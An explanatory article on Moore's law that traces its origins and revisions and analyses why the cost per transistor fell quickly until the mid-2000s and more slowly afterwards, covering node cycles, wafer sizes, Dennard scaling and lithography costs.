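# Moore's law and the slowing fall in the cost of a transistor

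## What did Moore's law predict, and what makes a transistor cheaper?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, now usually given as two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, an American chemist who published the first version in 1965 and co-founded the chipmaker Intel in 1968. It describes what the chip industry achieved for several decades and is not a law of physics. Transistors also became cheaper, which mattered more to the economy than their number. For a long time the cost of a transistor halved every two or three years. The decline slowed after the mid-2000s, and engineers, economists and chip buyers still disagree about how much.

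### Making chips by the wafer

A transistor is an electronic switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors, today often billions, and the wires that connect them. Chipmakers start with a wafer, a disc of silicon now usually 300 mm across, and print the same pattern on it many times by lithography, a kind of printing with light. They build up the chips layer by layer, then cut the wafer into separate chips. Since many of the steps treat the whole wafer at once, the factory's costs depend mostly on how many wafers it processes, and much less on how many transistors each wafer holds.

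Some of the chips on every wafer do not work. The share that work is called the yield, and the price of the working chips has to cover the cost of making the faulty ones. Chris Mack, a lithography engineer, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that yields had risen from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. It rises mainly when the industry moves to a new node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Traditionally, each new node made the smallest length a factory could reliably print 30% shorter, as the economist Kenneth Flamm explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). Because area is proportional to the square of length, each transistor then took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and density doubled. Nodes are still named after lengths, such as 28 nm, but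 the name no longer matches the size of any one part of the transistor.

### The cheapest size of chip

In 1965 Moore was running the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor in California, and integrated circuits were hard to sell. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that they cost much more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and that the main customer was the military. Critics also argued that, because only 10 to 20% of the transistors produced worked, a circuit of eight would work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power even at 20%, or fewer than three times in a million.

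That calculation treats each failure as independent of the others, which Mack explains was a mistake. Defects take up space on the wafer, and a single defect can ruin two neighbouring transistors as easily as one, so two transistors side by side run about the same risk as one alone. A chip's risk depends mostly on its area, so a designer who packs parts closely can fit more of them for little extra risk.

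In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore argued for the integrated circuit by plotting the manufacturing cost per component against the number of components on a chip, counting resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors. For simple chips, the curve falls steeply. A piece of silicon in its package costs nearly the same whether it holds five components or ten, so doubling the number almost halves the cost of each. But larger circuits run into more defects, which lowers the yield, and eventually the waste outweighs the saving. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number of components between these extremes.

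A toy model gives the same shape. Let it cost K to make one chip, good or bad, let n be the number of components on it, and let the yield fall off as e^(−n/m), where m is large if the process is clean and the patterns are fine. Then

cost per working component = K / (n × yield) = K × e^(n/m) / n

This is smallest, at about 2.7 K/m, when n equals m. If better manufacturing doubles m, the most economical chip has twice as many components and each costs half as much. Moore did not use this formula, but it shows why he could treat growing complexity and falling cost as one process.

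Moore estimated that cost per component was lowest on chips with about ten components in 1962 (as he later described the curves in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, 1995) and about 50 in 1965. For 1970 he expected about 1,000, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. At that rate, the cost per component would halve about every year and a half. So even in the original paper, Moore expected cost per component to fall more slowly than the number of components rose. A chip with twenty times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost, would cost twice as much.

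The paper's more famous forecast came from a different graph. Moore plotted Fairchild's first planar transistor, from 1959, as a chip with one component, then added the company's later circuits, up to one with about 60 components that was nearly ready for sale. The points lay close to a line that doubled every year. Extending the line ten years gave 65,000 components in 1975, which is 2 to the power of 16, one doubling for each year since 1959, rounded down.

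Ilkka Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the paper runs these two arguments together, one about where the cost minimum lies and the other about chips Fairchild had made. This probably explains a discrepancy that Tom Halfhill noticed in *Microprocessor Report* (2004). Fifty components doubling yearly from 1965 would make 1,600 by 1970 and 51,200 by 1975, but Moore gave 1,000 and 65,000. He took the 1,000 from the cost curves and the 65,000 from the line. Moore explained in 1995 that he joined the arguments because cost climbs so steeply beyond the minimum that nobody would sell a chip much more complex than the cheapest kind.

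Shrinking components played a small part in Moore's prediction. He calculated that at the precision Fairchild already had, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch if engineers wasted no space on the wiring between them. He thought raising the yield on such a large circuit would take engineering effort but no new science.

### From one year to two

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, found that the most complex chips had roughly followed his prediction. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he split the growth in components per chip since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Chips had become some 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32 times. Together these account for a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly the removal of unused space between components.

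Moore thought that clever design could add little more. His latest example, a memory chip called a charge-coupled device, already had its active parts side by side with almost nothing between them, and he estimated that better packing could increase the number of components on a chip by at most another factor of four. Further growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, so he expected it to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

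The two-year doubling time was rounded, since a factor of 640 in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore said in 1995 that larger chips and finer lines had supplied closer to 60% of the progress than half, but that he had not trusted his data that far. He also predicted the slowdown too late. He had expected it to be five years away because Intel was developing bigger charge-coupled memories, but these turned out to lose bits when stray radiation from their own packaging struck them. Intel dropped them, and the slowdown began at once.

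Tuomi is more critical of the 1975 paper. The memory chip at the end of Moore's line held 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, but his breakdown requires 64,000. If the plotted value is right, cleverness contributed a factor of 50, not 100. Tuomi's more serious criticism is that Moore changed what he was counting without saying so, from components on the cheapest kind of chip in 1965 to components on the most complex chip available in 1975. The number of components on the most complex chip can keep rising after the cost per component stops falling, so a chart of those chips is poor evidence about cost.

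Despite its flaws, the forecast became a target for chipmakers. Moore told Scientific American in *Gordon E. Moore* (1997) that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to keep pace with it to compete. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Fairchild and Intel, describes the law as a tool Moore used to push his engineers, sell chips and steer his equipment suppliers. Tuomi denies that the law drove anything and credits the industry's unusual economic conditions instead. But Moore wrote that once chipmakers saw a new node arriving every three years, they began to release one every two years to get ahead of each other, which is evidence against Tuomi's view.

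### Where the 18 months came from

Moore told Scientific American "I never said 18 months", although a doubling every 18 months is the version of his law that most people have heard. There are at least three accounts of where the figure came from, and in the most common one it came from David House, an Intel executive. According to a Wikipedia passage reproduced in Google's *Moore's Law, Part 1* (2013), House was predicting the performance of chips, and he combined the growing number of transistors with their growing speed. At the time, smaller transistors were also faster. If the number of transistors doubles every two years and their speed rises by about 12% a year, the product of the two doubles every 18 months.

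Flamm traces the figure to memory chips. From the mid-1970s, a new generation came out every three years with four times the capacity of the last, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Halfhill thinks people averaged Moore's 12-month and 24-month figures. The House story has the best support of the three, because Moore recalled, in an interview that Tuomi cites, an Intel colleague making the calculation it describes. Flamm's account instead explains why the figure seemed true to anyone who followed memory chips.

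The choice of interval is not a detail. Halfhill started from 50 components in 1965 and ran each version forward to 2004:

| Doubling time | Transistors on a chip in 2004 |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 37 million |

Intel's processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. The prediction of a doubling every two years comes closest, and the larger Intel chips exceeded it partly because so much of their area was memory, which packs transistors more densely than the circuits that calculate.

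### Three quantities under one name

Writers use "Moore's law" for at least three quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of one transistor, and the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Tuomi shows how the meaning shifted from one to another during the 1980s and 1990s, while writers usually kept the same 18-month period. These quantities can change at quite different rates, and much of the disagreement over whether Moore's law has ended is between people measuring different things.

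The number of transistors per chip rises when transistors shrink, but also when the maker produces a larger chip or fills it with denser circuits. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a version with 19 million, because it had moved some memory onto the processor's own piece of silicon. This increase does not mean that transistors became 60% cheaper in those months.

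The cost of a transistor is what the factory spends to make one that works, as distinct from the price it sells for. In the 1997 interview Moore said that memory chips had lost 80% of their price within a year. Demand had dipped, and the makers preferred to keep their factories running and sell for whatever they could get. Manufacturing costs had not fallen nearly as much. Price has to follow cost over many years, but the two can differ widely over two or three.

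Computing per dollar brings in what the transistors do:

computing per dollar = transistors per dollar × computing per transistor

The last term depends on how fast the transistors switch and how well designers use them. Tuomi notes that the Intel 8088, the processor in the original IBM PC, needed about 12 clock cycles for an average instruction, while processors from around 2000 could carry out three or more instructions per cycle. These gains make computing cheaper even when the cost of a transistor stays the same. When they end, computing per dollar grows more slowly, even if transistors keep getting cheaper.

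### What sets the cost of a transistor

For the cost itself there is an exact identity, which Flamm uses and which Intel has shown to its shareholders:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per good area of silicon) × (silicon area per transistor)

The first term is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the part of its area that ends up in working chips, so it depends on both wafer cost and yield. The second is the area per transistor, which is the inverse of density. The formula leaves out packaging, testing and the one-time cost of designing the chip, which is reasonable for a chip that sells in the millions but not for one that sells in the thousands.

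A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that it costs $5,000 to process, 80% of its area yields good chips, and each square millimetre holds 10 million transistors. A good square millimetre then costs 8.8 cents, and each transistor costs 8.8 billionths of a dollar. If the next node doubles the density and nothing else changes, the cost per transistor falls to 4.4 billionths. If the new wafer also costs 30% more to process, the cost falls only to 5.7 billionths, a saving of 35%. If the wafer cost doubles along with the density, the cost per transistor stays the same.

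Two of Moore's three causes of growth, finer lines and cleverness, reduce the area per transistor in the identity. The third, a larger chip, leaves that area unchanged because the chip holds more transistors but uses proportionally more silicon. The density gains in his 1975 breakdown multiply to 32 × 100, or 3,200, and in the same paper he put the fall in cost per function at "several thousand-fold". These rough figures are consistent with the cost of a given area of silicon having hardly changed.

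The cost of processing a given area of silicon hardly changed for decades. Moore liked to say that his industry sold real estate, at a price that stayed near a billion dollars an acre (about $25 per square centimetre). Mack gives three reasons. Yields improved, larger wafers spread many of the steps over more chips, and the machines' speed kept pace with their price. A lithography tool in 2015 cost 100 times as much as one from 35 years earlier, but it printed wafers 100 times as fast. Flamm, however, cites an estimate that processing cost per square centimetre rose by 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998. That estimate includes defective chips, so the cost per square centimetre of working chips rose more slowly as yields improved.

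If the manufacturing cost per unit area of silicon stays constant and each new node halves the area of a transistor, the cost of a transistor halves with each node. The annual fall then depends only on the time between nodes. With a new node every three years, the cost after one year is 0.5^(1/3), or 0.794, of what it was, a fall of 21%. With a new node every two years, it is 0.5^(1/2), or 0.707, a fall of 29%. Flamm's rule that manufacturing progress alone should cut the cost of a transistor by 20 to 30% a year comes from this calculation.

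Some studies report a yearly rate of decline and others a halving time, so it helps to be able to pass from one to the other. If cost falls by a fraction r each year, then after t years it stands at (1 − r)^t of its starting value. Setting this equal to one half and solving for t gives

halving time = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For r = 0.29 the result is 2.0 years.

| Halving time | Fall in cost per year | Rise in transistors per dollar per year | Transistors per dollar after ten years |
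|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 33% | 50% | 59 times as many |
| 2 years | 29% | 41% | 32 times as many |
| 3 years | 21% | 26% | 10 times as many |
| 4 years | 16% | 19% | 5.7 times as many |

People often confuse the middle columns, which express the same change in two ways. A 29% fall in the cost of a transistor is a 41% rise in transistors per dollar. The last column shows how much a seemingly small change in the yearly rate affects the result.

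The cost of a transistor can fall more slowly even when new nodes arrive on time. In the invented example, a new node doubles density every two years but adds 30% to the cost of a wafer, so the cost of a transistor falls by only 19% a year and takes 3.2 years to halve.

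## How fast did transistor costs fall before the mid-2000s?

Chipmakers introduced a new node about every three years until the mid-1990s, when every two years became normal. In the earlier period, new nodes alone would have halved the cost of a transistor every three years. Makers of memory chips cut the cost faster than that, mainly by improving their designs.

### Memory chips and the three-year cycle

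DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), which serve as a computer's working memory, led advances in chipmaking until the 1990s. Chipmakers sold more of them than of any other advanced chip and usually tried out a new node on them first. DRAM capacity quadrupled every three years until the mid-1990s. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, date the first chip of about a thousand bits to 1972 and the first of 64 million to 1996, which amounts to eight quadruplings in 24 years.

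A new node halves the area of each bit, so without other improvements a chip with four times as many bits would be twice as large. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, calculated that each generation of DRAM had been only about 1.4 times as large as the last. Better design accounted for the difference. A DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a small component called a capacitor, which cannot shrink freely because it has to hold enough charge for the chip to read. In the late 1980s designers began to build memory cells in three dimensions, so that a cell could hold its charge while covering less of the surface. They also added layers of wiring above the silicon to pack the parts closer together.

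If the cost of a square millimetre of working chip stays constant, the effect is easy to work out. After three years a chip has four times as many bits on 1.4 times the area, so

new cost per bit ÷ old cost per bit = 1.4 / 4 = 0.35

This is a fall of 30% a year, compared with 21% from new nodes alone. The cost of memory halved every two years, although new nodes came every three. Design contributed a factor of about 1.4 per generation, which compounds to more than ten over 20 years. In 1975, Moore had expected that cleverer packing could add at most a factor of four.

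Flamm's price index provides a separate check because it doesn't use chip dimensions. From 1974 to 1995, the quality-adjusted prices of DRAMs and microprocessors both fell by roughly 30% a year. The fall in DRAM prices slowed from 40% a year between 1975 and 1985 to 20% a year between 1985 and 1994. Flamm suggests that Japanese manufacturers were cutting the cost of processing wafers in the first period, helped by research projects that their government had partly funded. International trade disputes also affected prices in the second period.

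But the chips were still growing, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) reproduces a 1992 American industry plan in which DRAMs grow from 132 square millimetres to 1,000 by 2007. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (ITRS, 2005), a joint forecast by chipmakers in five regions, the growth in chip size eventually made the three-year cycle less economical. To limit that growth, many companies shortened the cycle to between two and two and a half years in the second half of the 1990s.

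### The move to two-year nodes

American chipmakers also had reason to hurry because they fell behind their Japanese rivals in manufacturing in the 1980s. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that this might threaten national security. The US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year. SEMATECH admitted only American companies and turned away Japan's NEC, even though NEC had a US factory. In 1992 it adopted a plan that put new emphasis on shortening the time between generations.

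No chipmaker can bring a node forward alone, because each node needs new tools and materials from many suppliers at the same time. The industry therefore began to publish roadmaps of what each node would require, and when, over the next 15 years. About 200 people from companies, universities and government worked on the first national roadmap at a workshop in Texas in 1992, with Gordon Moore as general chair.

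These roadmaps did not at first schedule a faster pace, and the 1992 and 1994 editions both spaced the nodes three years apart. Spencer and Seidel report that a 1991 workshop had considered reaching 120 nm by 2000, about one generation early, but that people in the industry questioned whether the acceleration would pay. The 250 nm node then arrived in 1997, a year ahead of plan, and the 1997 edition scheduled the next node for 1999. In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the international one.

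The ITRS committees kept forecasting a return to three years between nodes. They first noticed the faster pace in 1998, but in 1999 they still put the 130 nm node three years after the 180 nm node, according to the ITRS update for 2000. They forecast three-year intervals again in 2003. Such forecasts failed partly because companies treated the published dates as targets to beat, according to ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003).

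Flamm thinks coordination through SEMATECH and the roadmaps mattered, but doubts it was the only cause. Korean and Taiwanese companies were adding to the competition, and announcing a faster schedule may have been enough to persuade suppliers to prepare for one. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, attributes the acceleration to equipment makers bringing out better tools more often. The two accounts are compatible, since SEMATECH put much of its effort into the equipment makers. But Pillai's explanation depends on a model of how processors improved, and the faster supply of tools still needs to be explained.

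Intel was also trying to catch up with the DRAM makers. It had used DRAM to develop new manufacturing technology until it left that business in 1985. By 1991, when it adopted the 800 nm node, it was three years behind. Flamm calculates that by moving to a new node every two years, while the rest of the industry took three, Intel cut the gap to one year in 1995 and closed it in 1997.

Intel moved to smaller nodes faster after 1989, according to the dates Pillai gives for its processors. The length used to name each node fell from 10,000 nm in 1971 to 1,000 nm in 1989, an average of 2.8 years for each 30% reduction. It then fell to 45 nm by 2007, an average of 2.1 years per reduction. Catching up can explain Intel's speed only until 1997, but Intel kept roughly to a two-year cycle until 2014.

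### 1995 or 1998?

The industry's roadmaps originally dated the two-year cycle from 1995. In 2003 the DRAM makers supplied new data, which moved every node after 350 nm back by a year:

| Node | Year in the 2001 roadmap | Year according to DRAM makers in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1997 | 1998 |
| 180 nm | 1999 | 2000 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 2002 |

On the new dates, the first interval lasts three years and the two-year cycle begins in 1998. Much of the difference probably comes from how the arrival of a node is defined. ITRS had tightened its definition of production, which now required that customers had approved the chips, that one maker was shipping more than 10,000 a month, and that a second started within three months.

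Flamm nevertheless prefers a date in the mid-1990s. Three economists persuaded him with a record of when any chipmaker first produced chips in volume using each generation of lithography. By that measure, a 30% reduction took 3.0 years on average from 1969 to 1993, and 1.9 years from 1993 to 2005. This record has the advantage of not depending on a committee's changing definition. Choosing between the two sets of dates in the table makes little difference to the cost of a transistor over a decade, because they are never more than a year apart.

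### Larger wafers

Each new generation needed more expensive factories. Bell and Gray thought the price of a factory doubled with every three-year generation. Chipmakers offset much of the increase by moving to larger wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so if it costs, for example, one and a half times as much to process, each square millimetre costs a third less.

Flamm describes these changes as resets. The cost of processing a given area rose from node to node, dropped when the wafers grew, and then began to rise again. Even with the resets, this cost rose 5.5% a year, according to the figure he cites. That increase alone would have slowed the fall in the cost of a transistor from 21% a year to 16%, but better yields made up most of the difference.

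The 1992 roadmap set a target for the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer, which was to fall slightly, from $4.00 in 1992 to $3.50 in 2007. It gave each part of the process a share of that budget, with 35% for lithography. It allowed for the next wafer size to be anything from 200 to 400 mm. The 1994 roadmap fixed the size at 300 mm, which chipmakers adopted at the 130 nm node, around 2002. This was the last increase in wafer size, because the 450 mm wafer that Intel had expected at 22 nm never arrived. Estimates of cost declines from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s therefore include a benefit from larger wafers that later periods lack.

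### Better technology or thinner margins?

In the late 1990s, prices fell much faster than engineering improvements can explain. From the end of 1995, the quality-adjusted prices of both DRAMs and Intel microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year for three or four years. Flamm repeated his calculation assuming a new node, and four times as many components per chip, every two years. With the new node alone, costs would fall by 29% a year. With the usual improvements in design as well, they would fall by 41%, and even if chips had also stopped growing, by only 50%. He concluded that much of the remaining price decline was temporary, and suggested that the causes included swings in demand and stronger competition.

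Profit margins were one place to look. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially. In 2006 she and two colleagues, the same three economists who had dated the faster cycle from lithography, used company accounts to separate margins from costs. They started from the identity

price per transistor = (price / cost) × (cost per transistor)

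and treated any further change in the quality-adjusted price as a residual. The figures for DRAMs come from Micron Technology, the largest American producer, and those for microprocessors from Intel. All are average changes per year:

| Chip and period | Quality-adjusted price | Ratio of price to cost | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 1990–1995 | −14.9% | +14.5% | −24.6% |
| DRAM, 1995–2001 | −53.6% | −14.7% | −45.0% |
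| DRAM, 2001–2004 | −11.1% | +10.9% | −24.8% |
| Microprocessor, 1988–1994 | −30.0% | +2.8% | −32.1% |
| Microprocessor, 1994–2001 | −63.1% | −5.3% | −34.7% |
| Microprocessor, 2001–2004 | −40.5% | +11.2% | −25.5% |

Changes in margins explain most of the acceleration in the fall of memory prices. Micron's margins widened before 1995 and then narrowed at about the same rate, although its costs also began to fall nearly twice as fast. Margins explain less of the change at Intel, where the cost per transistor was already falling by 32% a year and then fell only slightly faster. The residual accounts for about 25 percentage points of the yearly fall in microprocessor prices after 1994. The economists think it mostly reflects improvements that a count of transistors misses, such as memory built into the processor, but it also includes any measurement errors.

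Microprocessor prices began to fall faster in 1994 and DRAM prices in 1995, so if two-year nodes started only in 1998, they cannot have set off the acceleration.

The cost figures are also imperfect, because they include research and other overheads and change with the mix of chips a company sells. Intel gave the three economists a narrower series, the manufacturing cost per transistor of its leading high-volume processors. That cost fell by a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no break in 2001, when prices began to fall more slowly. The economists concluded that technological progress had sped up in the 1990s, though by less than prices suggested, and had not slowed in 2001.

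### Which pace was normal?

The price falls of the late 1990s are a poor baseline because they make progress seem to collapse after 2001, even though new nodes still arrived every two years and Intel's manufacturing costs fell as fast as before.

New nodes arrived every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years afterwards. Either interval could be considered normal, so a later return to three years would only restore the older pace. But the cost of a transistor had often fallen faster than three-year nodes alone would imply. Spencer and Seidel, of SEMATECH, estimated that the cost of a component fell about 30% a year over nearly three decades, halving every 1.9 years. The industry's 1994 roadmap was a little more cautious. It called for the cost of a microprocessor transistor to fall fifty-fold between 1995 and 2010, halving every 2.7 years, and for the cost of a bit of memory to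 fall 85-fold, halving every 2.3 years.

A halving time of two years is a fair benchmark for the decade before the slowdown. It slightly understates the slowdown that followed, since Intel's 35% annual decline amounts to a halving every 1.6 years. A halving time of three years is at the slow end of the industry's longer record, and is about what a three-year node cycle delivers without design improvements. A halving time of four years would be too slow for either node cycle to explain unless processing costs were also rising.

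## What changed in chip making after the mid-2000s?

Around 2004, processors stopped getting faster at their old rate because they were overheating. Moore's law continued, and transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper for years afterwards. Their cost began to fall more slowly because each new node made a wafer more expensive to process, and chipmakers no longer had larger wafers to offset the increase.

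### Dennard scaling

In 1974 IBM engineer Robert Dennard and five colleagues worked out that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage in the same proportion makes it switch faster and use less power. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling.

A transistor uses power mainly when it switches, because it has to fill or drain a small store of electric charge. The amount of charge it stores per volt is its capacitance. If it switches equally often per clock cycle,

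power per transistor ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

where the clock rate is the number of cycles the processor runs through each second.

Suppose a new node makes every length 30% shorter. The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the designer lowers the voltage to 0.7 as well. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. The power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was. Its area also falls to 0.49, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. The buyer gets twice as many transistors on the same area, each 43% faster, and needs no extra electricity or cooling.

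All this depends on the voltage. If it stays where it was, the same shrink makes the chip hotter, even when the clock runs no faster:

| Relative to the old node | Voltage down 30%, clock up 43% | Voltage unchanged, clock up 43% | Voltage and clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Heat per square millimetre | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

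### Why the voltage stopped falling

Supply voltages fell from a standard 5 volts before 1990 towards 1 volt in the early 2000s, then almost stopped falling. The obstacle was leakage, the current that passes through a transistor when it should be off. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, rises above a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor switches slowly, but lowering the threshold too makes leakage grow exponentially.

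*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) gives a target for advanced transistors of at most 70 millivolts for each tenfold change in leakage. At 70 millivolts, lowering the threshold voltage by 30%, from 300 millivolts to 210, would multiply the leakage by 10^(90/70), or about 19. Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate, which had become extremely thin. New insulating materials largely solved that problem from 2007, but lowering the threshold voltage still increased leakage.

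Flamm dates the stall in clock rates to 2003 or 2004. Intel cancelled two planned processors in 2004, and its next designs ran at lower clock rates than the ones they replaced. Intel's fastest chips still ran at 4 GHz (4 billion cycles a second) in the mid-2010s. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 in a mainframe with advanced cooling, then slowed the clock in later models.

### More cores

Since faster clocks were no longer practical, chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A core that runs at half the speed can work at a lower voltage. If it needs only 70% of the voltage, two such cores do as much work as one fast core with about half the power (2 × 0.7² × 0.5 = 0.49).

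The drawback is that programmers have to divide the work between the cores. If a fraction p of a program can run on n cores at once and the rest has to run on one, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, the program runs 4.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one, and it can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores are used. Rewriting software is also expensive. Flamm notes that the quality-adjusted price of software has historically fallen much more slowly than that of processors, so buyers had been better off waiting for faster hardware than rewriting their programs.

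Flamm measured the effect on Intel's desktop processors with the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs. The integer tests include tasks such as video compression, and the floating-point tests are mathematical work such as weather prediction:

| Period | Integer performance, growth per year | Doubling time | Floating-point performance, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
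| 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 years | 64% | 1.4 years |
| 2000–2004 | 33–34% | 2.4 years | 33–34% | 2.4 years |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 4.4 years | 25% | 3.1 years |

Growth had already slowed before clock rates stalled. In the late 1990s chipmakers were shortening transistor gates even faster than they shrank other parts of the chip, and clock rates nearly doubled every two years, so 58% was an unusually fast pace. The tests also run one task at a time, so they understate how much extra cores sped up work that is easy to split between them.

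Heat limits that kind of work too. If the voltage and clock stay the same, a chip gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre after each shrink (last column of the heat table). To keep the heat constant, the chip can run only 70% of its transistors at full speed after one shrink and 49% after two. Engineers call the part that must be switched off "dark silicon". Researchers cited by Flamm expected it to make up as much as half of a chip by 2018. By then, personal computers were already slowing their clocks or idling some cores when a program tried to use them all.

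Gains in energy efficiency also slowed, but less sharply. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found in 2010 that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. He and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. At that rate efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the earlier rate. Some products improved much faster. AMD, an American processor designer, made its mobile processors 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, doubling their efficiency every 1.2 years. Koomey attributed this to better design and optimisation.

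The end of Dennard scaling slowed the growth in computing per transistor, but it did not slow the growth in the number of transistors a dollar could buy.

### The wafer that never came

Better yields, larger wafers and faster machines had kept the cost of processing silicon steady, but all three trends weakened. Raising yield from 20% to 85% cuts the cost of a working chip by more than three quarters, but raising it from 85% to 100% would cut it by only another 15%. Intel's processing cost per square millimetre rose at every node after 130 nm, according to figures that Flamm reproduces.

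Chipmakers had planned to offset such increases by moving to 450 mm wafers, the same proportional increase in diameter as the previous move. In May 2008 Intel, the Korean memory maker Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), agreed to aim for a pilot line by 2012. In their announcement, *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008), they described the move as a way to keep costs reasonable. They later worked on it in a consortium in New York State. McGrath (2017) reported in *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* that the consortium quietly wound down at the end of 2016.

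Shang-Yi Chiang, who was head of research at TSMC when it withdrew from the project to develop larger wafers, explained the decision in an oral history summarised by the trade site SemiWiki. In 2013 he told TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that larger wafers mainly helped big companies squeeze smaller ones. TSMC could have benefited while its rivals were smaller foundries, but its only competitors were now Intel and Samsung, both larger, and the project would tie up engineers it needed for other work. Chang held more than ten meetings before he agreed. Chiang recalls that when he told Bill Holt, Intel's manufacturing chief, of the decision, Holt walked away upset. Intel pulled back in 2014, reportedly because its factories were underused and it had an empty building waiting for equipment.

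This is one participant's memory of a dispute between rivals, but equipment makers also had reason to hesitate. They had paid for the move to 300 mm wafers. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, cites a 1997 SEMATECH study that found a wafer size stays in production for about 24 years so that everyone can recover their investment. Equipment makers could not see how they would ever recover theirs with 450 mm. In both accounts, the main obstacle was who would pay and who would benefit.

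The lack of a wafer larger than 300 mm explains only part of the slowdown. If a larger wafer had cut the cost of each square millimetre by a third, as in the example of the move to 300 mm, that one-time saving would have averaged 4% a year over a decade. Without it, a transistor cost that would have halved every two years would instead halve about every 2.3 years.

### Printing one layer in several passes

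Lithography added to the cost of a wafer as well. The smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring lines that a machine can print in one exposure is

minimum spacing = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

where the numerical aperture is a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. For years the best machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum spacing of 71 nm. The industry had expected to replace them at the 65 nm node with extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Intel reached 65 nm in 2006, but EUV entered mass production only in 2019.

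In the meantime, chipmakers printed the finest layers in several passes. One method splits the pattern between two masks, the stencils that the light shines through. The factory prints and etches half of the lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the other half in the gaps. Another method starts with widely spaced lines. The factory deposits a film along both sides of each line and then removes the original, which leaves two lines for every one printed, or four if the process is repeated.

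Every extra pass takes machine time and materials. If lithography makes up 35% of processing cost, as in the 1992 roadmap, printing half of the layers twice would make a wafer 17.5% more expensive, and a node that doubled density would cut the cost of a transistor by 41% instead of 50%. In practice, density did not always double. Vaidyanathan (2014) reported in a doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling*, that reducing the spacing by the full 30% was becoming unaffordable below the 20 nm node.

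Chipmakers also had to change the shape of the transistor. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel that carries the current, and it loses control of the current as the channel gets shorter. In 2012 Intel began selling chips in which the channel stands up as a thin fin, with the gate around three sides. These finFETs leak less, so voltages could fall a little further. They also take up less area, because part of the channel's width runs upwards. At the 2 nm node, chipmakers are moving to transistors in which the gate surrounds the channel completely. These structures keep density rising, but they are more complex to make.

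### Smaller gains in density

Transistor area stopped halving with each node, so shrinking offset less of the rise in wafer costs. At Intel, area fell by an average of 38% per node between 130 nm and 22 nm. Flamm attributes the smaller reductions mainly to the growing complexity of the wiring.

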